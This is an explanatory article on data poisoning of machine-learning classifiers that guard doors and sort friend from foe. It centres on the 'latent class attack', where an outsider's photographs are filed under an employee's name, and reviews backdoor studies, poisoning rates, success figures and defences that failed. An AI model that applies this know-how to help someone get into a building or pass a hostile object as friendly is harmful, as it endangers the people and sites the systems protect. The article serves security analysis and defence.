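# Poisoned classifiers and access control: how data poisoning can admit an intruder or pass a foe as a friend

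## How do recognition systems decide whom to admit, and what is data poisoning?

A biometric access control system opens a door, gate or account to a person based on a bodily trait such as a face, voice or fingerprint. Related systems sort objects, such as vehicles in a camera's view, into kinds that count as friendly or hostile. Modern versions of both use machine learning. Developers adjust a model, which is essentially a large set of numbers called weights, until it gives the right answers on labelled examples, rather than writing rules for telling one face from another. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these examples so that the system later makes errors the attacker wants, such as admitting an outsider as an employee or passing an enemy vehicle as a friendly one.

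Whether poisoning could open a particular door depends on how the door's system decides whom to admit and which parts of that system learn from examples.

### From the camera to the lock

Suppose an employee, Anna, walks up to an office door with a camera beside it. She enrolled some weeks earlier, when the system photographed her and stored an enrolment record. It can now compare whoever stands at the door with that record.

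The camera takes a picture, and software finds the face in it, turns it upright and shrinks it. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, reports that recognition software typically works on an image between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. Some systems also check at this stage for a printed photograph, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. The US standards institute, NIST, requires this check for faces in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover online login but not doors. The check would not stop an intruder who relies on a corrupted model, because that intruder shows the camera a real, undisguised face.

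Next, a neural network turns the small picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The model used in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) converts 76,800 colour values into 512 numbers. Developers train such networks on labelled photographs of many people until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

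The comparison itself is simple. If *a* is the embedding from the door and *b* the one in Anna's record, a common measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of the two lists equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and drops as they diverge. A password can be matched exactly, but no two photographs of a face are identical, so the system needs a threshold, a score at or above which it declares a match. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the supplier's advice. The score is not a probability. The National Academies point out that each developer uses its own scale, some from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000, so a score means little unless you know which product produced it.

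*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes an access module and gives its settings. The module computes a 512-number embedding of a face, finds the nearest embedding in its database, and accepts the person only if the distance between the two is below 1.0 and their cosine is above 0.4. (For embeddings of length 1, the cosine equals 1 − *d*²/2 at distance *d*, so any distance below 1.0 gives a cosine above 0.5 and the cosine limit never rejects anyone the distance limit accepts.) The module labels any other face "Unknown". A recognised person must also have permission for the zone that the camera covers.

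If every check passes, the lock opens and the system logs Anna's name and the time. If the system wrongly matches a stranger to Anna's record, it logs her as having come in, and she may find that hard to disprove. The National Academies mention a pharmacy employee who could not refute a claim that they had dispensed drugs to a fraudster.

### Verification, identification and the false match rate

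Face readers do two jobs. In verification, Anna first claims an identity, for example by presenting a badge, and the system compares her face only with the record under that name. In identification, she claims nothing, and the system searches all its records for her. Both are used at real doors. BioConnect, the vendor that published *How Facial Authentication Strengthens the Identity Layer of Enterprise Access Control*, sells verification, and *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) gives access control as an example of identification.

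The usual measure of security is the false match rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines it as the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The opposite error, a false non-match, occurs when two pictures of the same person score below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. At a door, a false non-match usually means an employee has to try again or call reception, so owners tend to set the threshold high. The National Academies give 1 false match in 10,000 as typical for access control.

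Suppose Anna's office has enrolled 200 people and runs at that rate. A stranger who has stolen her badge and tries a verification door faces one comparison, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. At an identification door the stranger's face meets all 200 records, and the chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 1 in 50. To bring that back to 1 in 10,000, the owner would need a threshold at which a single comparison goes wrong only about once in two million. The sum treats the comparisons as independent and equally risky, which real faces are not, but it conveys why NIST calls searching the harder task.

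Thresholds also transfer poorly to images of different quality. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold on good-quality police mugshots and then searched with degraded copies. At worst, the system recognised fewer than 2 per cent of enrolled people as enrolled, though it still rejected nearly all outsiders. Poor images therefore lock staff out rather than let strangers in. The security risk would come later, if an annoyed owner lowered the threshold to stop the complaints.

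The false match rate is an average over many pairs of people, so it can be very low even if one particular pair matches nearly every time. The National Academies report that identical twins, for example, almost always produce high-scoring false matches. A poisoner would like to create a similar match between an intruder and an employee who look nothing alike. The operator would be unlikely to notice this from daily use of the door, since almost everyone who approaches it is entitled to enter. The same survey notes that even if some demographic group had a false match rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the operator would rarely observe any effect.

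### A fixed list of people, or a comparison

Anna's door compares embeddings. The main alternative is a closed-set classifier, a model that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a door, the developer would train it on photographs of the site's staff, with one class per employee.

The two designs have much in common, since a classifier's network also boils the face down to a list of features. The difference lies in the last step. A classifier's final layer turns the features into *K* scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, one for each of the *K* employees, and a standard formula converts these into shares:

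share of employee *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ))

The employees' shares add up to 1, and the system names the employee with the largest share. No share is reserved for "none of these people", so the system identifies even a stranger as an employee. Designers can reduce this problem by having the system give no answer when the largest share is small, or by training the network to respond weakly to outsiders. But that training needs examples of outsiders, and Pangelinan and colleagues observe that a representative set is hard to assemble because the unknown people who turn up later are missing from it.

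The two designs differ in how they handle a new employee. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much an embedding reveals about a face, notes that a classifier's owner must retrain it to add or remove a person. A classifier with 200 classes, for example, has no class for a 201st person. An embedding system needs no retraining. The surveillance module with the two limits runs the newcomer's photographs through the same network and stores the resulting embeddings.

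Judging by suppliers' own descriptions, commercial access control systems today usually compare each user against a stored record. Motorola Solutions describes a reader that makes a template (the trade's word for the stored embedding or its equivalent), stores it with the user's entry permissions, and unlocks the door when a new template matches. Acre Security also uses the stored template, not a photograph, for every later comparison. These are product descriptions and neither gives a market share, but the research literature also suggests that this design is common. Wang and colleagues call embedding-based recognition modern practice and cite the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The door module from 2026 uses the same design.

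Zehavi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most published attacks on face recognition target standard classifiers, for which the developer fixes the list of identities before training. Such experiments can show that a classifier is vulnerable, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the door systems most suppliers describe are vulnerable too.

### What an attacker could corrupt

An attacker who wants Anna's door to accept someone else can tamper with three things: the training data, the model's weights, or the enrolment record. The training data are the labelled photographs from which the model learned, and training on corrupt data produces corrupt weights. An attacker with access to the model file can also edit the weights directly, as Zehavi and colleagues did. If the attacker tampers with the enrolment record instead, the model works as its developer intended but compares the face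 at the door with the wrong reference, for example a record under Anna's name that also contains another person's face.

When a site that uses embeddings hires a new employee, it adds an enrolment record and some permissions, and leaves the training data and the weights unchanged. A site that uses a closed-set classifier has to add photographs of the employee to the training data and retrain, which changes the weights. It may have no separate enrolment record, since the labelled training photographs serve that purpose. Whoever supplies the photographs of new staff is therefore supplying training data, and could poison it.

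At an embedding door, the same person could corrupt a record but would normally have no way to alter the model. According to the National Academies, training usually happens in the developer's laboratory and rarely uses data from the place where the system is installed. An attacker would have to get poisoned photographs into the developer's training collection, perhaps years earlier and without knowing which building the product would guard.

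Pictures from the site can nevertheless reach the model's weights in some systems. A cloud supplier can train on its customers' labelled photographs unless the contract forbids it, according to the National Academies. Some builders fine-tune a free public model by retraining its last layers on their own examples, a practice that Zehavi and colleagues describe as common. The enrolment record can also change without anyone enrolling again, because NIST allows login systems to update a stored template from later samples to keep up with changes in a person's appearance. An operator who wants to know where poison could enter has to ask about each of these arrangements, because the word "embedding" on a data sheet does not show which of them the system uses.

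### What data poisoning does

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Read strictly, this excludes tampering with an enrolment record, because the model does not train on it, though such tampering may have the same effect on who is admitted.

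Some poisoners want to make a system useless. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this by training a spam filter on junk mail that contained long runs of words from legitimate messages. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate mail. A similar attack at Anna's office would make the reader turn away so many employees that somebody propped the door open. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. It is hard to miss because it lowers the standard measures of accuracy.

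Targeted poisoning aims to cause one particular error without changing the rest of the system's behaviour. An attacker who can choose the labels only has to insert several samples under the wrong label for the model to learn it. For a classifier at a door, that would mean putting photographs of an outsider in the folder marked "Anna". Anna and her colleagues would still get in, and a test on staff photographs might well show nothing wrong. Researchers have mostly studied a harder version, in which the attacker can alter training images but not their labels. If a site lets one person both collect the photographs and name the files, an attacker in that role can use the easier method.

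The best-known form of poisoning is the backdoor, which works only when the input contains a trigger, meaning a particular mark or object. Gu and colleagues introduced it in 2017 under the name BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class, whatever else the image contained. Without the patch, the backdoor had no effect. Wenger and colleagues later poisoned face recognition systems using objects a person can wear, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. The attacker must poison the training data, and the intruder must then wear the right object at the door, where a guard can ask people to take off their sunglasses. The latent class attack, which Yang, Miller and Kesidis named in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection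 by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), needs no trigger, because the model has learned an entire undeclared class, such as one intruder's face, under the label of a known one.

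## What is a latent class attack?

Suppose Anna's office uses a closed-set classifier, and Boris, an outsider, mounts a latent class attack by getting photographs of himself into the training folder marked "Anna". The developer trains the model on the folder as usual, and it learns to label both faces "Anna". Boris can then pass as Anna at the camera without a disguise.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis described the attack in June 2026 for classifiers in general. They named access control as a possible target, but their experiments used small pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects.

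### The definition

The classifier has *K* known classes, numbered 1 to *K*. Its clean training set *D* consists of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* is the number of its class. The attacker chooses a latent class *z*, which is not among the *K*, and a target class *t*, which is. The poison *P* consists of pairs (*x*, *t*) in which every *x* is a genuine, unaltered image of *z*. The developer unknowingly trains on both sets together:

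*D*′ = *D* ∪ *P*

The poisoning rate compares the number of false examples with the number of clean ones:

poisoning rate = |*P*| / |*D*|

(Dividing by the whole of *D*′ gives a slightly lower figure.) If *f*(*x*) is the class that the trained model assigns to an image, then

attack success rate = (test images of *z* with *f*(*x*) = *t*) / (all test images of *z*)

The test images are pictures of the latent class that were not used in training. For Boris, the rate would be the share of new photographs of him that the model labels "Anna". Clean accuracy covers only the *K* known classes, so his photographs do not affect it.

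Wrong labels of this kind also occur by accident. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) distinguishes closed-set noise from open-set noise. If a dataset's only classes are cats and dogs, a dog labelled "cat" is closed-set noise because its true class is in the dataset, while a leopard labelled "cat" is open-set noise because its true class is not. A latent class attack is deliberate open-set noise in which the attacker takes every example from one unknown class and gives them all the same label.

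### Why the model absorbs the new class

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which for most classifiers is −log(share), where "share" is the share the model gives to the file's label. If the model gives "Anna" a share of 1 per cent on a photograph of Boris in her folder, the penalty is about 4.6, and at 90 per cent it is about 0.1. Because the label is the only indication of who is in the picture, training raises Anna's share on pictures of Boris labelled "Anna" exactly as it does on pictures of Anna.

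The training data contains no correctly labelled pictures of Boris to counteract the false ones. If the false pictures showed Carl, who also works there, the model would have to reconcile them with a folder of correctly labelled pictures of him. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports a related experiment. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their changes, so honest participants can gradually undo an attacker's work. Neves used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one test, the attacker taught the model to call dogs trucks while honest participants held correctly labelled dogs. In another, Neves removed dogs from the honest data and the attacker taught the model to call them cats. The attacks reached peak success rates of 93.6 and 94.7 per cent respectively.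 After the attacks ended and 600 rounds of honest training followed, the first rate had fallen to 54.7 per cent and the second only to 87.0 per cent.

That comparison is imperfect because a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the order was reversed. The attacker taught the model to label camels, the unknown class, as clouds, and success fell from 98 to 37.8 per cent, further than when beds, a known class, were taught as couches. Neves attributes this to the difficulty of teaching a model that camels are clouds. So the absence of correctly labelled examples to contradict the false label probably helps the attacker, but the choice of classes also matters.

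The model can learn to give Boris and Anna the same label without finding anything they have in common. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five joint labels. The network learned the labels, but its last layer of features still kept aeroplanes and dogs in separate groups. A clustering method with no access to the original labels could recover all ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy on test images. The latent class experiments below also produce a label that covers two unrelated classes in equal numbers, though they affect only one label. The CIFAR-10 result supports Yang, Miller and Kesidis's description, in which the model learns the latent class as a sub-class of the target. The second group may therefore leave a trace inside the finished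 model, which their detector is designed to find.

This is also why the attack needs no trigger. The features that distinguish Boris from other people lead the classifier to label him as Anna, and he always has those features. The door camera still has to show his face much as the poisoned photographs did.

The model may learn a broader association than the attacker intended. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) poisoned image classifiers with pictures that belonged to none of their declared classes, then tested them on other such pictures that had not been used in the poisoning. Many of the models also tended to assign these to the poisoned class, almost as if it were the class for anything unfamiliar. If the same happened at a door, the photographs of Boris would make the model more likely to mistake other strangers for Anna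 too. Boris gains nothing from those extra mistakes, and the effect could help or hurt him, though this is all an inference from pictures of objects.

The poison should hardly affect Anna's colleagues. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) reports that adding mislabelled images from the known classes to the CIFAR-10 training data reduced accuracy throughout, while the harm from adding images from outside those classes faded as their number grew. The experiment tested noise in general, not an attack on a single class, but the likely reason applies to both. A mislabelled picture of Carl teaches the model something wrong about Carl, whereas a picture of Boris mostly affects how the model handles inputs that the accuracy test never includes.

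### What the experiments found

To create a latent class, Yang, Miller and Kesidis took one of CIFAR-10's ten classes off the declared list and relabelled all its training images as one of the other nine. They trained a poisoned model for each of the 90 possible choices of removed class and new label. They did the same with ten classes from TinyImageNet, a harder collection of everyday objects. For comparison, they trained ten clean models on each dataset, leaving a different class out of the data each time. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 for TinyImageNet, both common image-recognition networks.

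| Average over models | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Clean accuracy of poisoned models | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| Clean accuracy of clean models | 93.5% | 74.0% |

The poison lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 points on TinyImageNet. On both datasets the attack success rate is slightly higher than the same models' clean accuracy, so the models assigned the latent class to its false label about as reliably as they assigned legitimate classes to their true ones. The lower success rate on TinyImageNet may be due more to the classifier than to the attack, since a model that misclassifies a quarter of its ordinary test images will also miss many of the attacker's.

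Despite these averages, the attack may still fail on particular pairs. With an average of 93.4 per cent over 90 models, up to 11 of them could have had a success rate below one half. For TinyImageNet, the same arithmetic allows up to 41. An attacker at a real door has one face and one target, and would care about the success rate for that pair, not the average.

The poisoning was also heavy. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each poisoned model learned from 5,000 false examples and 45,000 genuine ones, a ratio of 11.1 per cent. Half of the 10,000 images with the target label were false. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tried no lower ratio, so their results don't show how few photographs Boris would need.

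It is also unclear whether the poison's share of one class or its share of the whole training set matters. Suppose Anna's office has 200 employees with 50 photographs each. Adding 50 photographs of Boris to Anna's folder would make him half of the folder, as in the experiment, but would enlarge the whole training set by only 0.5 per cent. The 2026 experiments cannot show which share matters, because every model had nine classes of equal size and a dose of poison as large as one class.

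Berta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on all ten classes, but added a group of related CIFAR-100 classes, such as fruit and vegetables, to one of the ten, such as horses. On the standard split of the data, that is about 2,500 false training images, equal to 5 per cent of the clean total and a third of the images under the target label. The attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time. They also built a classifier for 100 people's faces and added an outsider to one person's class. This attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. If the outsider had about as many photographs as each of the others, the poison was roughly 1 per cent of the data. This suggests that a small share of the whole dataset can be enough when it is a large share of the images under the target label. However, they did not systematically vary the amount of poison.

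The face test also fills a gap left by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, who used no faces, voices or other biometric data. But it tested a closed-set classifier on photographs from a research collection and did not involve a camera or a door.

### What would a clean model have done?

A closed-set classifier must put every image somewhere, so even a clean model would place some latent images in the target class. The 2026 paper does not give this baseline, but it can be worked out. Take a clean model that has learned nine classes and has never seen a dog. Let *q*₁ be the share of dog pictures that it puts in class 1, *q*₂ the share in class 2, and so on. Every picture goes into exactly one class, so

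*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₉ = 1

and the average of the nine shares is 1/9, however unevenly the model spreads the dogs. The same holds when any other class is the unknown one. Over all 90 ordered pairs, the success rate without poison therefore averages exactly one in nine, or 11.1 per cent. (This equals the poisoning rate only because both set one class against nine.) Against that baseline the poison added about 82 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66 on TinyImageNet, so there is no doubt that it worked on average.

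The baseline for a single pair could be far from one in nine. A model that has never seen a dog would presumably label many dogs as cats and very few as ships. But for each unseen class, at most one of the other nine classes can receive more than half of the images, so at most 10 of the 90 pairs can have a baseline above 50 per cent. Lookalike classes therefore cannot account for the CIFAR-10 result.

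Resemblances between classes can distort results for hand-picked pairs. Dey and Islam (2026) show this for trigger attacks in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They measured how often models trained with entirely correct labels put triggered images into the attacker's class, and found 0.1 per cent for trucks taken as deer but 6.1 per cent for dogs taken as cats. The second figure would probably be much higher for models that had not learned what a dog was. Neves reports that for several choices of classes the success rate already exceeded 60 per cent at the start of the attack. A final rate of 95 per cent for dogs taken as cats may therefore owe much to the resemblance between them. Yang, Miller and Kesidis avoided this problem by testing every ordered pair. Berta and colleagues excluded the outside class that most resembled the target, then tested clean models on the same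 outside images and found that they put them in the target class at chance level.

At a door with *K* employees, the chance that the system takes a stranger for one particular employee is on average 1/*K*. This baseline is 0.5 per cent for Anna's office. But a plain closed-set classifier takes every stranger for some employee, so it would let Boris in without any poison. The poison would change only the name in the log and which doors open for him. This would help him if Anna could enter the server room and most of her colleagues could not.

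The attack matters more at a door that turns people away when the largest share is small. A clean model might well reject Boris, but a poisoned one has learned to give Anna a large share for his face and would probably let him through. Operators should worry about this case most, but the attack success rate in the 2026 paper does not measure it, because it counts only which class has the largest share. A fuller test would set a minimum share that admits nearly all staff, then compare how often clean and poisoned models admit the outsider.

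### Which earlier attacks came close?

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues came close to the latent class attack in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). They collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines aeroplanes and labelled them "truck". Adding rotated copies gave them 784 images for training and 196 for testing, which they used to attack a federated CIFAR-10 model. CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes but no pictures of Southwest's, so little in the training data contradicted the false label. The attack weakened when honest participants also held Southwest aeroplanes with the correct label. It was also easier to plant in a wide network than in a narrow one, which suggests that spare capacity helps a model store the exception.

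Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues called such inputs edge cases and defined them as examples with a small but non-zero probability under the ordinary data. They excluded inputs with zero probability, arguing that these are easier to detect. Unlike a Southwest aeroplane, which is a rare member of a known class, Boris belongs to no known class and so falls into the category they excluded.

Neves addressed that category in January 2025, describing an "out-of-distribution backdoor" in which the attacker takes examples from a class missing from the honest data and trains the model to assign them to one of its known classes. Yang, Miller and Kesidis gave almost exactly the same definition 17 months later, apart from the notation. Neves got the idea from a crash in which a Tesla hit a camel on a highway. According to one hypothesis, the car's software had never learned about camels and mistook the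 animal for a cloud of sand. Neves asked whether an attacker could cause such an error on purpose.

The attack worked, at least in simulation, though the peak success rates for dogs and camels overstate its effectiveness somewhat. The attacker's dataset had 512 images, about 205 of them mislabelled, far fewer than the 5,000 in the 2026 experiments. But in the simplest version, one malicious device was among the ten that trained the model in each of 300 rounds, so its few images had much more influence than they would have in an ordinary training set.

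Berta and colleagues use an equally close definition. Their attacker adds examples, all with the same label, from any source that overlaps little or not at all with the original data. This definition is slightly broader than a latent class attack, because the added images need not belong to a single class. Berta and colleagues assume that the company training the model adds the poison itself, and they call the result a semantic backdoor.

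That term usually refers to something narrower. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a semantic backdoor as one that responds to a natural feature of the input, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any image in training or in use. Its standard example is a classifier that has learned to call green cars frogs. In another, a model that reads digits takes an 8 on a blue background for a 3, with a success rate of 98.3 per cent. One could stretch this definition to cover Boris by treating his face as the natural feature. But in these examples the feature works like a naturally occurring trigger. The green car belongs to a known class, and other cars still count as cars. A defender can therefore look for the class that loses some of its members, whereas in a latent class attack no known class loses any.

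Label-only backdoors are easier to tell apart from a latent class attack because they still depend on a trigger when the classifier is in use. The two are similar during training, when the images are genuine and only labels are false. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant an ordinary backdoor by changing only training labels. They chose which labels to change by imitating the way a conventionally poisoned model learns. Changing 2 per cent of CIFAR-10's labels gave a success rate of 99.4 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

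| Attack | Are the training images altered? | Is the input's true class on the declared list? | What sets off the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | Yes | Usually | An added mark or object |
| Label-only backdoor | No | Yes | An added mark |
| Semantic backdoor, as Sun and colleagues define it | No | Yes, in their examples | A rare natural feature, such as a car's green paint |
| Latent class attack | No | No | Membership of the latent class |

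As this history shows, the attack is older than its name. Jha and colleagues noted in 2023 that someone who controls the labels can easily make a model misclassify unaltered images, and that the hard part is planting a trigger by the same means. The 2026 paper cites their work and that of Sun and colleagues, but not that of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, Neves or Berta and colleagues. It adds a test of every ordered pair of classes in ordinary, centralised training, an explicit link to access control, and a way to look for a latent class in a finished model without its training data.

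The most closely related work since June 2026 is the October paper by Dey and Islam on label-only backdoors. Its attacks still rely on a trigger and involve only known classes, so it does not show how well the latent class attack would work with less poisoned data or against a rule for rejecting inputs from unknown classes.

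## Can a few mislabelled photographs make a face classifier admit an intruder?

Yang, Miller and Kesidis poisoned their models heavily and gave them no rule for rejecting strangers. An older study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), used far less poison and included such a rule. It describes a hypothetical company that admits its staff by face instead of by badge. A corrupt member of the team that collects the training photographs adds a few images under the name of an employee who can enter most rooms. The company's classifier then learns to identify the insider as that employee.

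Five false images were enough to make the classifier accept a photograph of the wrong person every time. But every test image was a copy of that photograph, so the result doesn't show whether the person in it could have walked up to a camera and been accepted.

### The badge experiment

The insider in this scenario doesn't know the type of network or the rest of the training data. To simulate the company, Chen, Liu and colleagues used stills from YouTube videos. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and set aside ten images of each person for testing.

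They attacked two closed-set classifiers. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch on the poisoned data, using images of only 47 by 55 pixels. VGG-Face, which has 38 layers, was already trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities, so they retrained only its last layer. With either model, a face counted as recognised only if one name received a probability above 0.85. Anything lower counted as "not sure", which in an access control system would presumably mean refusing entry.

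For the attack most similar to a latent class attack, they picked a random photograph and chose a random person not shown in it as the target class. They made five copies of the photograph, shifted every colour value in each copy by a random amount of at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and labelled the copies with the target's name. After training, they tested the classifier on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies.

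DeepID accepted all of these as the target in each of ten trials, with shares close to 1. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was between 97.50 and 97.85 per cent, compared with 97.83 per cent for a model trained on clean data. With five copies, the attack also succeeded 100 per cent of the time against VGG-Face.

Five images in 600,000 is less than one in 100,000. An average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so the poison made up roughly 1 per cent of a typical target's folder, compared with half in the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2026. The training procedure partly offset this small share. Each pass through the data drew 90 images from every folder, to stop people with many images from dominating. In a folder of average size, one of the five copies would come up about once per pass, and DeepID's training ran for 450 passes. A network trained hundreds of times on nearly the same picture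 under the same name can memorise it.

The same study also used glasses as a trigger. Chen, Liu and colleagues pasted purple sunglasses onto photographs of various people and labelled the images with the target's name. They needed 57 of these images to reach a success rate of about 90 per cent against DeepID. That was more than the previous attack required, but the classifier then identified almost anyone wearing those sunglasses as the target.

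### One photograph is not one person

Chen, Liu and colleagues added the noise to imitate differences between cameras. But a shift of 5 in 255 is hard to see, while a second photograph of the same person may differ in pose, expression, light and background. They attribute the attack's success to the poisoned and test copies coming from the same distribution, which an intruder at a door cannot arrange.

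One of their own checks suggests that the backdoor may work only with the poisoned photograph itself. When they tried other images, the classifier never assigned any of them to the target, even without the 0.85 limit. They count this in the attack's favour, since nobody else can use the backdoor by accident. However, they do not say whether any of those images showed the same person, so we cannot tell whether a different photograph of that person would work.

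The accuracy figures cannot settle the question either. The photographed people came from the same dataset as everyone else, so each already had a folder of correctly labelled pictures. If the poison had made the classifier misname all ten of one person's test images, accuracy would have dropped by 10 in 12,830, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between trials.

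Those folders also put the photographed person in a known class, so the main test was not a latent class attack. In a later test that came closer, Chen, Liu and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, and used each of the 50 pictures in turn as the one to copy. Five copies again gave 100 per cent success every time. Before the poisoning, the training data presumably included no pictures of the friends, just as the data at Anna's office would include none of Boris. But the researchers report no test in which they poisoned the classifier with one picture of a friend and then tried a different picture of the same friend.

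They did use new pictures to test the glasses trigger. They trained on real photographs of four friends, plus some edited images, and tested on the fifth friend. Wearing the sunglasses, two friends passed in all five of their photographs after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some of theirs after 200. This was a different attack, but it shows that a perfect score on copies can greatly overstate how well an attack works on new photographs.

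If only the poisoned photograph works, the intruder would have to hold it up to the camera on paper or on a screen. Printing and re-photographing it would change it by more than a little noise, and a check for fake faces might stop it anyway. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how to poison such a check so that it passes one chosen kind of fake as a live face, but the intruder would then need to tamper with the training of two models.

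### Would a fresh photograph work?

Experiments with objects suggest that poison made from a single view works poorly on other views, and that using several views helps considerably. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to make poison that would work on unseen pictures of a car by using several photographs of it. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled images without changing their labels. An earlier method given one view of a car succeeded mainly on similar views. The paper's own method, given ten views and altering 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, succeeded on 90 per cent of the car's remaining views for one common network. On a harder dataset it succeeded on 56 per cent for cars, and 55 per cent for objects photographed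 in different lighting and against two backgrounds.

These figures cannot be applied to mislabelled faces, but *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a similar test on people. The researchers trained a network to judge whether two pictures show the same person, and poisoned it to report a match whenever one of the pictures showed the attacker. Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They used ten photographs of him to poison the network and three others to test it, taken with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds and poses.

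With 1 per cent of the training pairs poisoned, a single new photograph passed as 56 to 79 per cent of the enrolled people, depending on the photograph. With 3 per cent poisoned, it passed as 85 to 98 per cent of them, compared with below 2 per cent for a clean network. The least successful photograph was a side view, and the researchers attributed its lower success to the poison containing mostly frontal pictures.

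So a network can learn from ten photographs to admit a person, not just a particular picture. But Guo and colleagues had full control of the training, and even at the lower dose they used those ten photographs in about 200,000 of some 20 million training pairs. Their network also compared faces instead of choosing from a list of names. We therefore can't infer from this result what five or ten files in Anna's folder would do to a classifier.

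There is some reason to think a few mislabelled photographs would have a large effect. A good face network gives similar features to different pictures of one person, even someone who was not in its training data. If the last layer learns to label one photograph of Boris "Anna", it will probably also give his other photographs a higher score for "Anna". It is harder to guess whether those scores would pass a limit of 0.85. The face test by Berta and colleagues also suggests that the effect carries over to other photographs, but it does not show how few mislabelled ones would be enough. Yang, Miller and Kesidis also tested on unseen images, but only of object classes and with far more poison.

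A fairly simple experiment would close the gap. Researchers would train a classifier on a few hundred people and choose outsiders who have no folder of their own. They would file between one and 50 genuine photographs of an outsider under an employee's name, then test the classifier with photographs of the outsider taken on another day with another camera. They would measure how often the employee's share exceeds the acceptance limit and run the same photographs through a clean model as a baseline. Varying the size of the employee's folder would show whether the poison's share of that folder matters more than its share of the whole dataset.

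The photographs need to be split by occasion, because neighbouring frames of one video are near copies and a random split would bring back the problem of 2017. The results should also be reported separately for each of many pairs of outsider and employee.

### The defences that failed in 2017

Chen, Liu and colleagues tried three ways to stop their own attacks. Counting the images under each name failed because the numbers already varied so much in the clean data that a few extra images did not stand out. Counting might work better at a small site. If Anna's office takes exactly 20 photographs of every employee, a folder with 25 is easy to spot, unless the insider also removes five genuine ones.

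They then averaged the whole training set, measured how far each image lay from the average, and discarded the most distant 5 per cent as unusual. On 600,000 images this would discard about 30,000, yet it removed none of the poison. The method ignores the labels, and the only thing wrong with a photograph of Boris in Anna's folder is its label. It is otherwise an ordinary picture of a face. Comparing each picture with the others under the same name would have tested the idea better, but they did not try that.

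The remaining defence was to start from a clean model, which is why they included VGG-Face, whose first 37 layers had not been trained on poisoned images. The sunglasses attack then needed more poisoned images, with 115 giving 86 per cent success and 230 giving 93 per cent. Starting clean gave no protection against the five copies of one photograph. The last layer matches features to names, and the company has to train that layer on its own staff photographs, including the poisoned ones. An operator who fine-tunes a reputable public model on local pictures is in the same position.

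### What later defences look for

Recent work on poisoned face classifiers has mostly dealt with triggers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) search a trained network for the wearable object that sets off its backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The right object was among their five best guesses 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a brute-force search. A latent class attack doesn't use a trigger object, so there is none for this kind of search to find.

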